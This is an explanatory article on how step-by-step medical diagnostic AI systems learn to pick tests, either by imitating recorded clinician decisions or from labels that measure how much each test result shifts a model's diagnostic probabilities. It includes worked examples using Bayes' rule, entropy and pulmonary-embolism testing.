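# Should a medical AI investigate patients the way clinicians do? Training on expert decisions and on the model's own probability changes

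## How step-by-step diagnosis works and where training labels come from

Medical diagnosis means finding the disease that explains a patient's symptoms. Clinicians seldom have all the facts they need at the start, so they collect them in a work-up, a sequence of questions, examinations and tests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) trace attempts to automate work-ups back to a kidney-disease program of 1968. They explain that the early systems spread slowly because experts had to supply the probabilities linking findings to diseases. Large language models learn from text and need much less of this work from experts. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), one such tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

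A diagnostic AI that works step by step must learn which question to ask or which test to order next. It can learn from records of what clinicians did, or from labels that measure how much each finding changed a model's own probabilities. The two methods can produce different work-ups for the same patient, and it is not obvious which work-up is better.

### The work-up as a loop

In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran their system, Decision2Care, on the case of a patient with pain in the upper right abdomen shortly after gallbladder removal. After every step, they read out the system's differential, the list of diagnoses still considered possible, here with a probability for each. From the history alone, the system gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89, although the gallbladder had been removed, and gave pulmonary embolism (a blood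 clot in the lungs) 0.05. The probability of embolism, which was the correct diagnosis, rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a chest CT.

The system forms a differential from the current findings, selects a next step, receives the result and updates the differential. It repeats this loop until it stops and commits to a diagnosis. In Decision2Care, the model assigns a probability to every remaining action, and a fixed program carries out the most probable one. "Give the final diagnosis" is one of the actions, so the system chooses when to stop in the same way it chooses any other step. Its differential is read out separately and does not affect which actions it takes. In *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use one language model to pick the next test and another to name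 the disease and judge whether there is enough evidence to stop.

A diagnostic policy is a rule that maps what is known about a patient to the next step, or to stopping with a diagnosis. *Learning Diagnostic Policies from Examples by Systematic Search* (Bayer-Zubek, 2012) shows a small one for diabetes as a decision tree. It starts with body mass index. Patients with a small index are diagnosed as healthy, while those with a large index get an insulin test before any diagnosis. Each test and each kind of misdiagnosis has a cost, and the best policy has the lowest expected total cost. The model assumes that tests leave the patient unchanged and that each result arrives before the next decision. Emergency departments routinely break both assumptions, because invasive procedures can harm patients and clinicians order blood tests in batches.

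A policy's accuracy doesn't show how it investigates patients. Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult published cases into interactive exercises and priced every test. OpenAI's model o3, with a plain prompt, diagnosed 78.6% of them correctly at an average cost of $7,850 per case. The same model reached 79.9% at about $2,400 when it used MAI-DxO, a set of prompts that makes it play a panel of five physicians, one of whom argues for cheaper tests. The prices are rough because they come largely from one American health system's list, but a threefold difference in cost still means the two set-ups investigated patients very differently.

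### How a result changes the probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of each update. It needs the probability of disease before the test and two properties of the test. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Then 90 of the sick test positive, but so do 180 of the healthy. A positive result therefore raises the probability of disease from 10% to 90/270, or 33%. In general:

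P(disease | positive) = sensitivity × prior / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)]

The 33% becomes the starting probability for the next test. Using that test's published sensitivity and specificity is safe only if the two tests err independently among patients with the same disease status, which may not be true of two scans of the same organ. Language models usually skip this arithmetic and return a probability directly from the text of the record, so researchers have to measure whether their updates are the right size.

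Entropy measures how uncertain a differential is. It is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the candidate diseases. Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, works through an example of four diseases with probabilities of 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. Their entropy is 1.75 bits, which is also the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the disease. The entropy would be 2 bits if all four diseases were equally likely, and zero if one were certain.

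A large change in probability need not reduce entropy. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* recounts an objection from 1990 that a positive test raising the probability of a disease from 10% to 90% leaves entropy unchanged, because the probabilities of having and not having the disease simply swap. The patient's situation has still changed greatly, so anyone who wants to reward informative tests must say whether "informative" refers to the change in probability or to the drop in uncertainty.

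All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. A model can rank patients well without being calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite two British models of heart-disease risk that ranked people almost equally well. At the usual 20% threshold for intervention, one selected 110 of every 1,000 men, while the other selected 206 because it overestimated risk. In a work-up, an agent that commits to a diagnosis at 90% will stop too early if the diagnoses it gives that probability are correct only 70% of the time.

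*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that appraisals across medicine have repeatedly found that studies of machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other measure. Bao and colleagues tested how well their system's confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones, but left calibration to future work. The rise from 0.05 to 0.96 in the embolism case therefore shows which results changed the model's estimate and in which direction, but does not establish that 96 of 100 such patients would have an embolism.

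### Three sources of a training signal

To improve a policy, a training procedure needs some signal that one next step was better than another. Three sources of this signal are in use, and they have quite different data requirements.

A clinician label records what a clinician did next in the same situation. Creating these labels requires patient records with reliable times, so that a program can pair each order with what the clinician knew before placing it. The labels don't require the eventual diagnosis, and hospitals hold many such records. In *ClinicNet*, Wang, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on the records of 57,624 patients to predict clinical orders. It predicted 47% of the orders that clinicians placed, and 32% of its predictions matched orders they placed. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) formalizes this approach for treatment decisions as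 finding the policy closest to the one that generated the records. That objective has no term for whether the patient benefited, so a model can satisfy it perfectly by reproducing bad practice.

A probability-change label scores a question or test by how much it changed a model's diagnostic probabilities. Shen and colleagues first train a model to diagnose from complete records and then freeze it. They compare the probability it assigns to the true disease with and without a particular test result, and train the test-picking model to favour the tests that raised this probability most. This method requires a confirmed diagnosis, a recorded result for every test to be scored, and a diagnostic model accurate enough to score them. It does not require a record of which test a clinician would have preferred, but clinicians' choices still influence the labels because a real record contains results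 only for the tests that somebody ordered.

Shen and colleagues' score measures the realised change in probability, after the actual result is known. The alternative is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty that a test should bring, computed before its result is known. In Benish's four-disease example, the least common result of a test supplies 0.625 bits of information, but the test's expected gain is only 0.345 bits. Computing expected gain requires additional data on how often patients with each disease give each answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Information Seeking*, estimate those frequencies from a training population of synthetic patients. At 2,000 identical points in the questioning, they also compared a rule that sought the largest drop in entropy with a rule that gave more weight to missing severe diseases. The rules selected different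 questions at 11.4% of these points, and each question scored better under the rule that selected it.

An outcome reward is a training signal based on the final result of a work-up. In *CDPR* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the simplest version is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A fuller version subtracts penalties for the number of tests, their cost and requests for unavailable tests. Training with this reward requires a confirmed diagnosis and a way to answer whatever the agent asks for, since an agent in training will try sequences that no clinician followed. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) uses a simulated clinic to answer the agent, so the quality of the training depends on the quality of the invented results.

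Outcome rewards also come only at the end of a case. Peng and colleagues point out that a reward for correctness alone gives an efficient work-up the same score as one that reached the answer after many needless scans. Researchers therefore combine outcome rewards with other signals. *PCQC* (2026) adds labels for individual questions, computed with a frozen diagnostic model, to a reward for the final diagnosis. Its mean accuracy across four benchmarks was 63.1%, compared with 58.7% for training on the final reward alone, and it used a third fewer rounds of questions. This is decent evidence that step-level labels help a model reach the recorded diagnosis sooner, but it isn't evidence about whether a clinician would have asked the same questions.

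### What "matching clinicians" can mean

An AI can match clinicians in its final diagnosis, the tests it orders, the sequence of those tests, its reasons for acting, or the safety limits it observes. The dispute is about the last four, since nobody proposes that a diagnostic system should aim for anything but the correct diagnosis.

Even agreement on the diagnosis is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because the benchmark answer is usually the diagnosis the hospital recorded. Bao and colleagues examined four cases out of 546 in which Decision2Care was confident and wrong. In one of them, the CT scan was taken the day after gallbladder surgery. The system coded the abdominal bleeding described in the scan report, and the benchmark counted this as an error because the hospital had recorded the inflammation that led to the operation.

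Concordance, the usual measure for the set of tests, is how closely an AI's choices match those recorded for clinicians. Peng and colleagues doubt that there is one right answer to match, because many paths legitimately lead to a correct diagnosis and experts rarely agree on a single next step. A guideline offers a firmer but different standard. For 9 of 11 diseases, Decision2Care obtained the test on which the relevant guideline bases the diagnosis in 71 to 99% of runs. Clinicians' actual orders may depart from the guideline, so a system can match one well and the other poorly.

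The order of tests matters even when the tests are the same. *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* (2026) gives an example in which two tests produce the same final results in either order, but the information that justified the second test differs. Bayer-Zubek adds that reordering tests changes a policy's expected cost, since a cheap test done early can make an expensive one unnecessary. Some developers still use clinicians' sequences as a guide. The instructions in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) direct the model to use the test orders recorded in patients' charts as a reference for choosing and sequencing first-line tests.

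Reasons are harder to compare, because two identical work-ups can rest on different evidence. Bao and colleagues tested what the system relied on by deleting results and repeating the diagnosis. Removing the pancreatic enzymes lipase and amylase lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points in the 37 pancreatitis cases that had them, so the system was relying on the tests that the guideline names. In another pancreatitis patient, though, an ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis" and the system adopted that wording as its diagnosis. The researchers comment that a clinician would have weighed the report against the history, the examination and the blood tests. Deleting results shows what a diagnosis depended on, but not why the system ordered the test.

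Safety limits define which steps an agent must not take and when it must hand the patient to a human. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) assesses these limits by scoring the validity of each action and the agent's deferral to humans, along with the final diagnosis. Decision2Care uses a confidence threshold. Of 546 cases, it kept 269, diagnosed 265 of those correctly, and flagged the other 277 for clinicians to review. A hospital could require such limits and still accept a system that orders different tests than its doctors would, and in a different sequence.

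## Learning from recorded clinician decisions

Training on clinician labels usually means behaviour cloning, which treats each recorded decision as the right answer. A developer extracts pairs of situations and actions from patient records, fits a model that predicts the action from the situation, and runs that model on new patients. Because the training data come from existing records, the developer doesn't have to experiment on patients to get them.

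### From patient records to a policy

Real records rarely pair each situation with the action that followed it. *AI-Driven Diagnostic Assistance in Medical Inquiry* (2024) processed about 900,000 outpatient records from 76 hospitals in Shenzhen, China, for a system called MedRIA. A language model read the free text and converted the emergency records into values for 862 possible features, such as whether the patient had a cough or a high platelet count. This gave a set of findings for each patient but not the order in which the physician had collected them. The paper therefore set the order of the main stages itself, putting the history first, then the physical examination, then tests.

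Sometimes the clinicians' actions are missing from the data too. *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO* (2026) deals with children on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The raw data didn't include the times of the clinicians' interventions, so the researchers inferred an intervention whenever certain control variables changed by more than a threshold set by physicians. Smaller adjustments counted as no action, regardless of the clinician's intent.

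Once the pairs exist, the developer trains the model to give high probability to the actions that clinicians took. The usual loss function is the log loss:

Loss = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

N is the number of recorded decisions, and π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to aᵢ, the action the clinician took in situation sᵢ. Suppose a clinician ordered a chest CT. If the model gave that order a probability of 0.6, the decision adds 0.51 to the sum (using natural logarithms), and if it gave only 0.05, the decision adds 3.0. Training adjusts the model to make the average as small as possible. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) compares the log loss with a cruder version that counts the decisions on which the model and the expert differ.

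Every order has equal weight in this sum, so a routine blood count matters as much as the scan that settled the diagnosis, and routine orders are far more common. If clinicians split 60–40 between CT and ultrasound in situations that look identical in the records, the loss is lowest for a model that gives the two tests probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, even if one of them is clearly better.

### How small errors compound

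The model is trained on situations that resulted from clinicians' choices, but in use its own choices create the situations after the first step. Suppose nearly every clinician starts with blood tests for a certain kind of abdominal pain, but the model orders a CT first. Its next decision then starts from a record with a scan and no blood results. The training data contain few such records, so that decision is less reliable. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this effect as an inability to recover after a mistake.

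Doubling the length of a work-up can more than triple the number of wrong steps. Suppose a model errs on 2% of steps while it is on familiar ground and, in the worst case, gets every step after its first error wrong. A 10-step work-up then contains 1.0 wrong steps on average, and a 20-step work-up contains 3.7. If the model recovered immediately from each error, the averages would be only 0.2 and 0.4.

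The general bound has the same form. The model falls short of the expert by at most about R × H × ε, where ε is the model's average error rate in the situations the expert reaches, H is the number of steps, and R is the most value a whole sequence can yield. If each step can contribute up to one unit of value, R equals H, and the shortfall can grow with the square of the number of steps.

The classic remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The model acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation the model reached, and the developer adds those answers to the training data. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on software repair in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, with a larger language model as the expert. Their smaller student model solved 22.9% of a standard set of problems after training on successful expert sequences,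 and 27.3% with DAgger. A student about twice the size solved 23.4% and 29.8%, respectively. They also measured how far the student's choices diverged from the expert's in situations the student had reached by itself. With ordinary cloning, the divergence fell and then rose again as training continued, but with DAgger it stayed low.

A language model will answer far more of these questions than clinicians will. A diagnostic version of DAgger would also ask clinicians about work-ups that no real patient went through, so somebody would have to invent the test results. The ECMO researchers call live interaction during training "ethically and practically impossible" for children in intensive care.

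Theoretical work also suggests that cloning needs less fixing than people thought. Foster and colleagues proved that, with the log loss, the number of expert examples needed does not have to grow with the length of the task. This holds if the total value at stake stays fixed, one rule governs all the steps, and the class of models includes the expert's rule. Experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game agreed with the theory. The last condition is especially hard to meet in medicine. If a clinician reacts to a patient's grey skin and the record doesn't mention it, no model can reproduce the clinician's rule from that record. The best results also assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. When the expert's choices vary, as clinicians' choices do, the quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

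But work-ups are fairly short. Physicians in MedRIA's emergency data made about 13 inquiries per patient, so errors probably compound less there than in a long software task. Even eliminating this problem would only make the model as good as its expert, because Foster and colleagues' guarantee measures how far the model falls short of the expert and assumes nothing about how good the expert is.

### What an order does not explain

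A CT order may reflect something the clinician saw at the bedside, a protocol, fear of litigation, a billing rule or a habit, and the record rarely shows which. *Drivers of Routine Inpatient Laboratory Overuse and Preferred Stewardship Interventions Among Residents* reports that hospital residents, who place many of the orders, respond to team norms, ordering defaults and the expectations of senior doctors, and often order tests they consider unnecessary. In *GPs’ perspectives on diagnostic tests for children*, general practitioners attributed differences in testing to factors including individual tolerance of risk, requests from parents and local systems.

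These motives account for a good deal of testing. *Impact of an Educational Intervention on Adherence to Minimum Laboratory Re-testing Intervals* cites research suggesting that 20–30% of inpatient tests are unnecessary, and lists habit and the wish for reassurance among the causes. *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases* cites estimates that clinicians could have replaced up to 30% of emergency imaging studies with more appropriate ones at the time of ordering. Behaviour cloning has no way to exclude these orders, so they enter the loss like any others.

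Workload can affect which tests a physician orders, and researchers can measure it even though the order doesn't mention it. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* (Martini, Monas and Hodgson, 2026) analysed 287,925 visits to one American emergency department. After adjustment for the patients' age, complaint and urgency, physicians ordered a CT with injected contrast for 21.8% of the first patients they saw in a day and for 19.6% of the seventeenth. The rate of CT without contrast, which is quicker to arrange and common in suspected stroke, did not change. Most earlier studies instead found more imaging when departments were busy, but they generally measured crowding across the department rather than one physician's load.

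The effect is a problem for imitation in either direction. A model trained without data on the physician's queue will average over the queue's effect, while one trained with that data will learn to scan fewer patients late in the shift, copying a response to time pressure that the software isn't under.

Records also lack answers to questions that nobody asked. MedRIA made about 14.2 inquiries for each emergency record in the test data, and the record held answers to only 8.3 of them. The system named the recorded diagnosis in 68.4% of cases using its own inquiries, compared with 74.4% for a baseline model given everything the physicians had written down. The developers attribute the drop to the missing answers. Some of the unanswered questions may have been pointless and others better than the physician's, but the data don't show which. MedRIA's training reward also gave no credit for questions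 the physician hadn't asked, which pushed the system towards the physicians' questions even when it was supposed to be looking for informative ones.

### Selective labels

Missing answers are a bigger problem when a developer wants to know whether clinicians were right to order a test. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive short of breath. Clinicians scan 200 of them and find a pulmonary embolism in 40. Another 8 of the 800 unscanned patients have an embolism that nobody finds. The true rate is 4.8% (48 in 1,000), but the rate among patients with a known result is 20%. A model trained on the known results learns how likely an embolism is in patients whom clinicians chose to scan.

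Selective labels are outcomes known only for the patients whom a clinician chose to test. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), the developer wants P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y given the recorded facts X, but the data supply only P(Y | X, D = 1), where D = 1 means that the human decision made the outcome observable. Plain behaviour cloning avoids this problem because it learns only whether the clinician ordered a scan, which is recorded for every patient, and not whether the scan was a good idea.

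The standard statistical correction gives more weight to tested patients who resemble untested ones. If a scanned patient's recorded facts implied a one-in-ten chance of a scan, that patient counts ten times. This works only if the record contains the reasons for scanning and every kind of patient had some chance of a scan. De-Arteaga and colleagues concentrated on the second requirement. If experts never test a certain group, the data contain no tested patients from that group to give extra weight to.

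They proposed using the experts' judgement for those groups. They first trained a model to predict the human decision. Where the predicted probability that humans would choose the option that reveals the outcome was very low (below 5% in their experiments), they treated the humans' implied prediction as the truth and added those cases to the training data. The standard correction could then handle the rest. The method assumes that experts are right when they agree with one another.

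The researchers tested the idea on calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and the data show whether a child was later placed outside the home only for those calls. On the real data, the extra labels did not change overall performance, probably because staff dismissed few calls with that much consistency. The method helped a great deal on partly artificial data, but the researchers had marked as harmless every case outside the group that staff nearly always investigated. This guaranteed that the experts were right wherever they were consistent.

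That assumption could be badly wrong in medicine. If clinicians consistently dismissed a certain kind of chest pain in young women, the method would label those women as healthy in the training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues left such shared misconceptions to future work. Their correction may have lasted less well than their comparison of two models, which plotted the predictions of a model trained on outcomes against those of a model trained on human decisions. Where the outcome model predicts high risk in cases that experts confidently dismiss, either the model or the experts must be wrong. The existing records don't show which, because nobody followed those cases up.

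### Variation between clinicians

A hospital's records come from many clinicians who test at different rates, not from a single expert. Martini and colleagues' data are well suited to measuring these differences because an automatic system assigned patients to the 77 physicians in rotation, which left the physicians little room to choose their cases. Differences between physicians accounted for 2–5% of the variance in imaging decisions, depending on the type of scan.

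That share is small because most of the remaining variance comes from the patients and from chance, but physicians still differ noticeably. For contrast CT, a physician one standard deviation above the average had about 1.5 times the average odds of ordering the scan. At that ratio, if the average physician would scan a patient 21% of the time, a physician one standard deviation above the average would scan that patient about 28% of the time, and a physician one standard deviation below would do so about 15% of the time.

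Differences between institutions can be much larger. *Electrolyte Testing Variability Among Critically Ill Children With Viral Bronchiolitis* reports that, in paediatric intensive care, differences between hospitals accounted for 32% of the variability in whether a child had any electrolyte test and 44% of the variability in repeated testing. The analysis covered one diagnosis and adjusted for patient-level factors, but the researchers had no access to the reasons for the tests or to the results, and they declined to call the variation overuse.

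Adjusting for differences between patients can increase or reduce the measured variation in testing. *Variation in the use of primary care-led investigations* covers English general practices before a cancer diagnosis. After excluding 2.5% of practices at each extreme, it found that the odds of a blood test were 4.3 times as high in the practices that tested most as in those that tested least. Adjusting for patients raised the ratio to 6.3. In *Temporal trends and practice variation of paediatric diagnostic tests in primary care*, a study of British children, adjustment narrowed the range from 0–2,249 tests per 1,000 child-years to 424–732. For a model that imitates clinicians, the differences that matter are those that medical need, severity and patient preference do not justify. *Reducing Unwarranted Variation in Emergency Department Laboratory Test Ordering* calls these unwarranted variation,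 which may mean too few tests or too many.

A developer who pools the records of many clinicians gets a policy that averages their habits, weighted by how many patients each of them saw. If the system takes the most probable action at each step, it follows the majority even when the minority is right. Training on one admired physician would give a more consistent target but much less data, so cloned policies usually learn from whichever clinicians were on duty. The median physician in Martini and colleagues' study saw 2,436 patients in six years, whereas the order-prediction network ClinicNet was trained on the records of more than twenty times as many patients.

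### Pathologists at work

Pathology avoids some of these problems. A pathologist examines a digital slide by moving across it and zooming in and out, and software can log every movement. The file also contains the whole slide, so a developer can check what was in the parts the pathologist skipped, whereas a blood test that nobody ordered has no result to check.

*PathStream* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recorded five pathologists examining 1,791 slides from ten organs, with one pathologist per slide. The viewer logged the visible area ten times a second. At the end of each session, the pathologist wrote down the microscopic findings and a diagnosis, which a sixth pathologist verified. Pathologists then watched replays of the sessions, marked each moment when new tissue features appeared, and described what was visible. These labels are far more detailed than a list of orders, but producing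 them took work beyond routine care.

The researchers used 988 of the recordings to train PathStream, a fairly small model that works with both images and text, and kept 403 for testing. Another AI model scored its diagnoses from 0 to 100 for relevance, meaning how well each claim agreed with the pathologist's diagnosis. PathStream scored 77.87. The best of three other models trained on the same recordings scored 62.76, and the best model without this training scored 30.98. PathStream scored lower on slides from three other clinical centres (72.87) and on slides of skin, an organ absent from its training data (65.90), but it stayed well ahead of the comparison model on both.

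PathStream imitates only part of how a pathologist investigates. It learns when a new view deserves a comment, how to describe it and what diagnosis the accumulated views support, but not where to look next. The pathologist makes that choice throughout, and choosing the next step is all that a diagnostic policy does.

Liao and colleagues also took a version of the model that scored 68.22 and removed parts of its training one at a time. Without training on the written descriptions, the score fell to 34.47, so the experts' intermediate observations contributed a great deal to the final answer. Without training on the diagnoses, it fell to 4.64, although the model still spoke at the right moments and described the tissue about as well as before.

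Most slides in the dataset have only one recording, so they can't show how much pathologists differ. For one colon slide, though, the researchers made three recordings. The pathologists visited different regions and returned to tissue in different orders, and PathStream reached the reference diagnosis from all three paths. One slide is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a policy could depart from an expert's path and still reach the reference diagnosis.

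Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) studied differences and errors directly in *PathoGaze1.0*. They recorded the eye movements, mouse movements and slide views of 11 pathologists at one American medical centre during 1,140 readings of lymph-node slides, some of which contained breast cancer that had spread. In the first of two experiments, ten pathologists read the same 60 slides. They correctly read every benign slide, 94.7% of the slides with tumour deposits larger than 2 millimetres, and only 41.2% of those with deposits between 0.2 and 2 millimetres. The researchers deliberately included many small tumours, so these figures don't give an error rate for everyday practice.

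Pairs of pathologists gave the same rating 75.7% of the time. This corresponds to a kappa of 0.555, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.770 on the benign slides and large tumours, and 0.382 on the benign slides and small tumours. Eight of the pathologists rated some of the same slides again a year later and repeated their earlier diagnosis in 57 of 70 cases. A model that perfectly reproduced a pathologist's first diagnoses would therefore disagree with the same pathologist a year later on nearly a fifth of the slides.

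The recordings make it possible to say where a missed tumour got lost. Thai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of error:

- In a navigation error, the pathologist never brings the tumour into view at a sufficient magnification.
- In a search error, the pathologist's gaze never rests on the tumour.
- In a recognition error, the gaze rests on it for less than half a second.
- In a decision error, the gaze rests on it for longer and the pathologist still reaches the wrong diagnosis.

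One pathologist never looked directly at a 0.27-millimetre tumour and misdiagnosed the slide. Another went through 135 views of a slide with a tumour of almost the same size and also misdiagnosed it, so a longer search did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. These examples are somewhat uncertain because the eye-tracker was less accurate in five of the recording sessions.

This slide collection comes with the tumours already outlined, so a developer can discard the readings that missed the tumour and train a model to imitate the rest. Most work-ups have no equivalent of the outline. The recordings also lack the pathologists' reasons. In the first experiment, Thai and colleagues asked for a short written rationale with each reading, but found the notes too brief to be useful and switched to interviews.

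### Describing clinicians instead of copying them

The same records can also be used to find out how clinicians decide. *Explaining by Imitating* (Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues, 2023) introduces INTERPOLE, a method for this, and applies it to diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. INTERPOLE is a form of interpretable policy learning, which fits a policy that a person can read.

INTERPOLE breaks a clinician's behaviour into two parts. One describes how the clinician's beliefs change with each result. It has the form of Bayes' rule, but its probabilities are whatever best explains the recorded decisions, and they need not match how tests behave in reality. The other part links beliefs to actions. Each action has a typical belief at which the clinician takes it, and the closer the current belief is to that point, the more likely the action:

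π(a | b) ∝ exp(−η ‖b − μₐ‖²)

Here b is the current belief (a probability for each possible condition), μₐ is the typical belief for action a, and η sets how sharply the clinician switches between actions.

Suppose there are two options, ordering a scan and sending the patient home, and the typical belief that the patient is ill is 60% for the scan and 10% for sending them home. The boundary is halfway between, at 35%. At a belief of 70%, with η set to 5, the formula gives the scan a probability of 97%. A colleague can judge whether that boundary seems too low. A neural network trained by ordinary cloning might predict the same orders just as well, but it has no explicit boundary for the colleague to check.

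The separation also allows different explanations of the same habit. A clinician who orders too many scans may overestimate the chance of disease after a weak finding, or may judge the risk correctly but act at a low threshold. Better information about the test would correct the first, while the second may be a defensible attitude to risk. INTERPOLE selects the most plausible combination of beliefs and threshold given the data. But orders alone may fit more than one combination, so its account of what a clinician believed is best treated as a hypothesis to check with the clinician.

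Hüyük and colleagues contrast this aim with reproducing the expert's actions (imitation learning) and with matching the expert's performance by inferring their goal (apprenticeship learning). Apprenticeship learning assumes that the expert pursued that goal optimally. INTERPOLE assumes neither unbiased beliefs nor optimal choices, so it can also be used to study biased clinicians. Revealing that a group of doctors reacts too strongly to one memory test would be a successful result for INTERPOLE, but a cloned policy that fitted the same doctors equally well would order the extra scans.

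## Labelling tests by how much they move the model's probabilities

Clinicians' records show which tests they ordered, but not how much each test contributed to the diagnosis. Probability-change labels use a working diagnostic model to estimate that contribution.

### From a finished case to a set of labels

The basic procedure has seven steps:

1. Take a recorded case with a confirmed diagnosis, and hide everything except the opening history.
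2. Read the probability that the diagnostic model gives to the confirmed diagnosis.
3. Reveal the recorded result of one test and read the probability again.
4. Store the difference as that test's label, and hide the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other test that has a recorded result.
6. Reveal one of the results for good and go back to step 2, until no results remain.
7. After labelling many cases, train a selector, which sees only the findings so far and learns to prefer the tests that earned high labels.

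On new patients only the selector can choose tests, because nobody yet knows their diagnoses or results.

To get probabilities from the language model, Shen and colleagues take its internal scores for the names of four diseases and rescale them to add up to 1. Other developers ask the model to write down a number between 0 and 1. The two methods can give different probabilities, and either may be badly calibrated.

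The procedure is appealing because no clinician has to annotate the steps. Peng and colleagues point out that clinicians qualified to label work-ups are scarce and expensive. A case with 20 results takes 21 readings to label the first step, and 211 to label every step along one path. Doing that for thousands of cases is possible with software but not with a panel of physicians.

### A worked example

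Suppose a patient has a 20% probability of pulmonary embolism and two tests are available. D-dimer is a blood test for fragments of dissolved clot, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.50. CT angiography is a scan of the arteries in the lungs, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. These are round numbers for illustration. Bayes' rule gives the probability of embolism after each result, and the label is the change in the probability of the patient's true state, either embolism or no embolism.

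| Result | Share of patients | Probability of embolism afterwards | Label if the patient has an embolism | Label if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-dimer positive | 59% | 0.322 | +0.122 | −0.122 |
| D-dimer negative | 41% | 0.024 | −0.176 | +0.176 |
| CT positive | 22% | 0.818 | +0.618 | −0.618 |
| CT negative | 78% | 0.026 | −0.174 | +0.174 |

For a patient without an embolism, the probability of the correct answer starts at 0.80. A negative D-dimer raises it by 0.176 and a negative CT by 0.174, so the D-dimer gets a slightly better label. But half of the patients without an embolism have a positive D-dimer, which lowers the probability by 0.122. The test then gets a negative label, even though the decision to order it was the same.

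Expected information gain averages over a test's possible results, so it doesn't depend on which one the patient got. The differential starts with an entropy of 0.72 bits. After a D-dimer, the average entropy is 0.59 × 0.907 + 0.41 × 0.165 = 0.60 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.12 bits. After a CT, the average is 0.22 × 0.684 + 0.78 × 0.172 = 0.28 bits, for an expected gain of about 0.44 bits. Before counting cost or radiation, the CT's expected gain is therefore nearly four times the D-dimer's.

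If the realised change is measured as a difference in base-2 logarithms, its average over all patients, with and without embolisms, equals the expected gain, which is 0.12 bits for D-dimer and 0.44 bits for CT. A single realised label is therefore a noisy measurement of the expected gain, and the noise averages out over many similar patients. This holds only if the model's probabilities are right and the patients with recorded results are typical of those who might have the test.

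### Learning from results already in the record

Shen and colleagues' method, latent diagnostic trajectory learning, uses the logarithmic version of the realised change:

G(a) = log p(y | h, result of a) − log p(y | h)

Here y is the confirmed diagnosis, h is what is known so far, and a is the test. Logarithms measure ratios, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

The method then turns the labels for all available tests into target probabilities:

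q(a) = exp(G(a)/τ) / Σ exp(G(b)/τ)

The sum runs over the available tests b. The temperature τ controls how strongly the target favours the best test. Suppose the patient without an embolism has a false-positive D-dimer and a negative CT. The target is 0.41 for D-dimer and 0.59 for CT with τ = 1, and 0.03 and 0.97 with τ = 0.1. A negative label therefore lowers a test's share of the target but doesn't reduce it to zero.

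Training adjusts the selector's probabilities to match these targets. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are the same and grows as they differ more. Freezing the diagnostic model keeps the labels from changing while the selector learns from them.

The selector can't tell in advance who will have a false positive, so for patients who look alike it learns the average of their targets. In the embolism example, with τ = 1 and tests that err independently, that average is about 55% for CT and 45% for D-dimer. CT correctly ranks first, but the preference is much weaker than the fourfold difference in expected gain would suggest. Lowering τ to 0.1 raises CT's share to about 74%, but as τ approaches zero, it falls back to about 56%. This happens because 38% of patients have no embolism and test negative on both tests, and for them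 D-dimer's label is higher by only about 0.001. The two tests still share the target almost equally for these patients at τ = 0.1, but D-dimer gets all of it as τ approaches zero.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark of 2,400 hospital cases, each with one of four abdominal diseases. The selector could choose a physical examination, laboratory tests or imaging. The full system diagnosed 93.4% of the test cases correctly, close to the 94.2% that the fine-tuned diagnostic model achieved with complete records. Choosing tests at random gave 84.8%, still better than two earlier agents (74.9% and 81.3%). Much of the system's accuracy therefore seems to come from its diagnostic model rather than its choice of tests.

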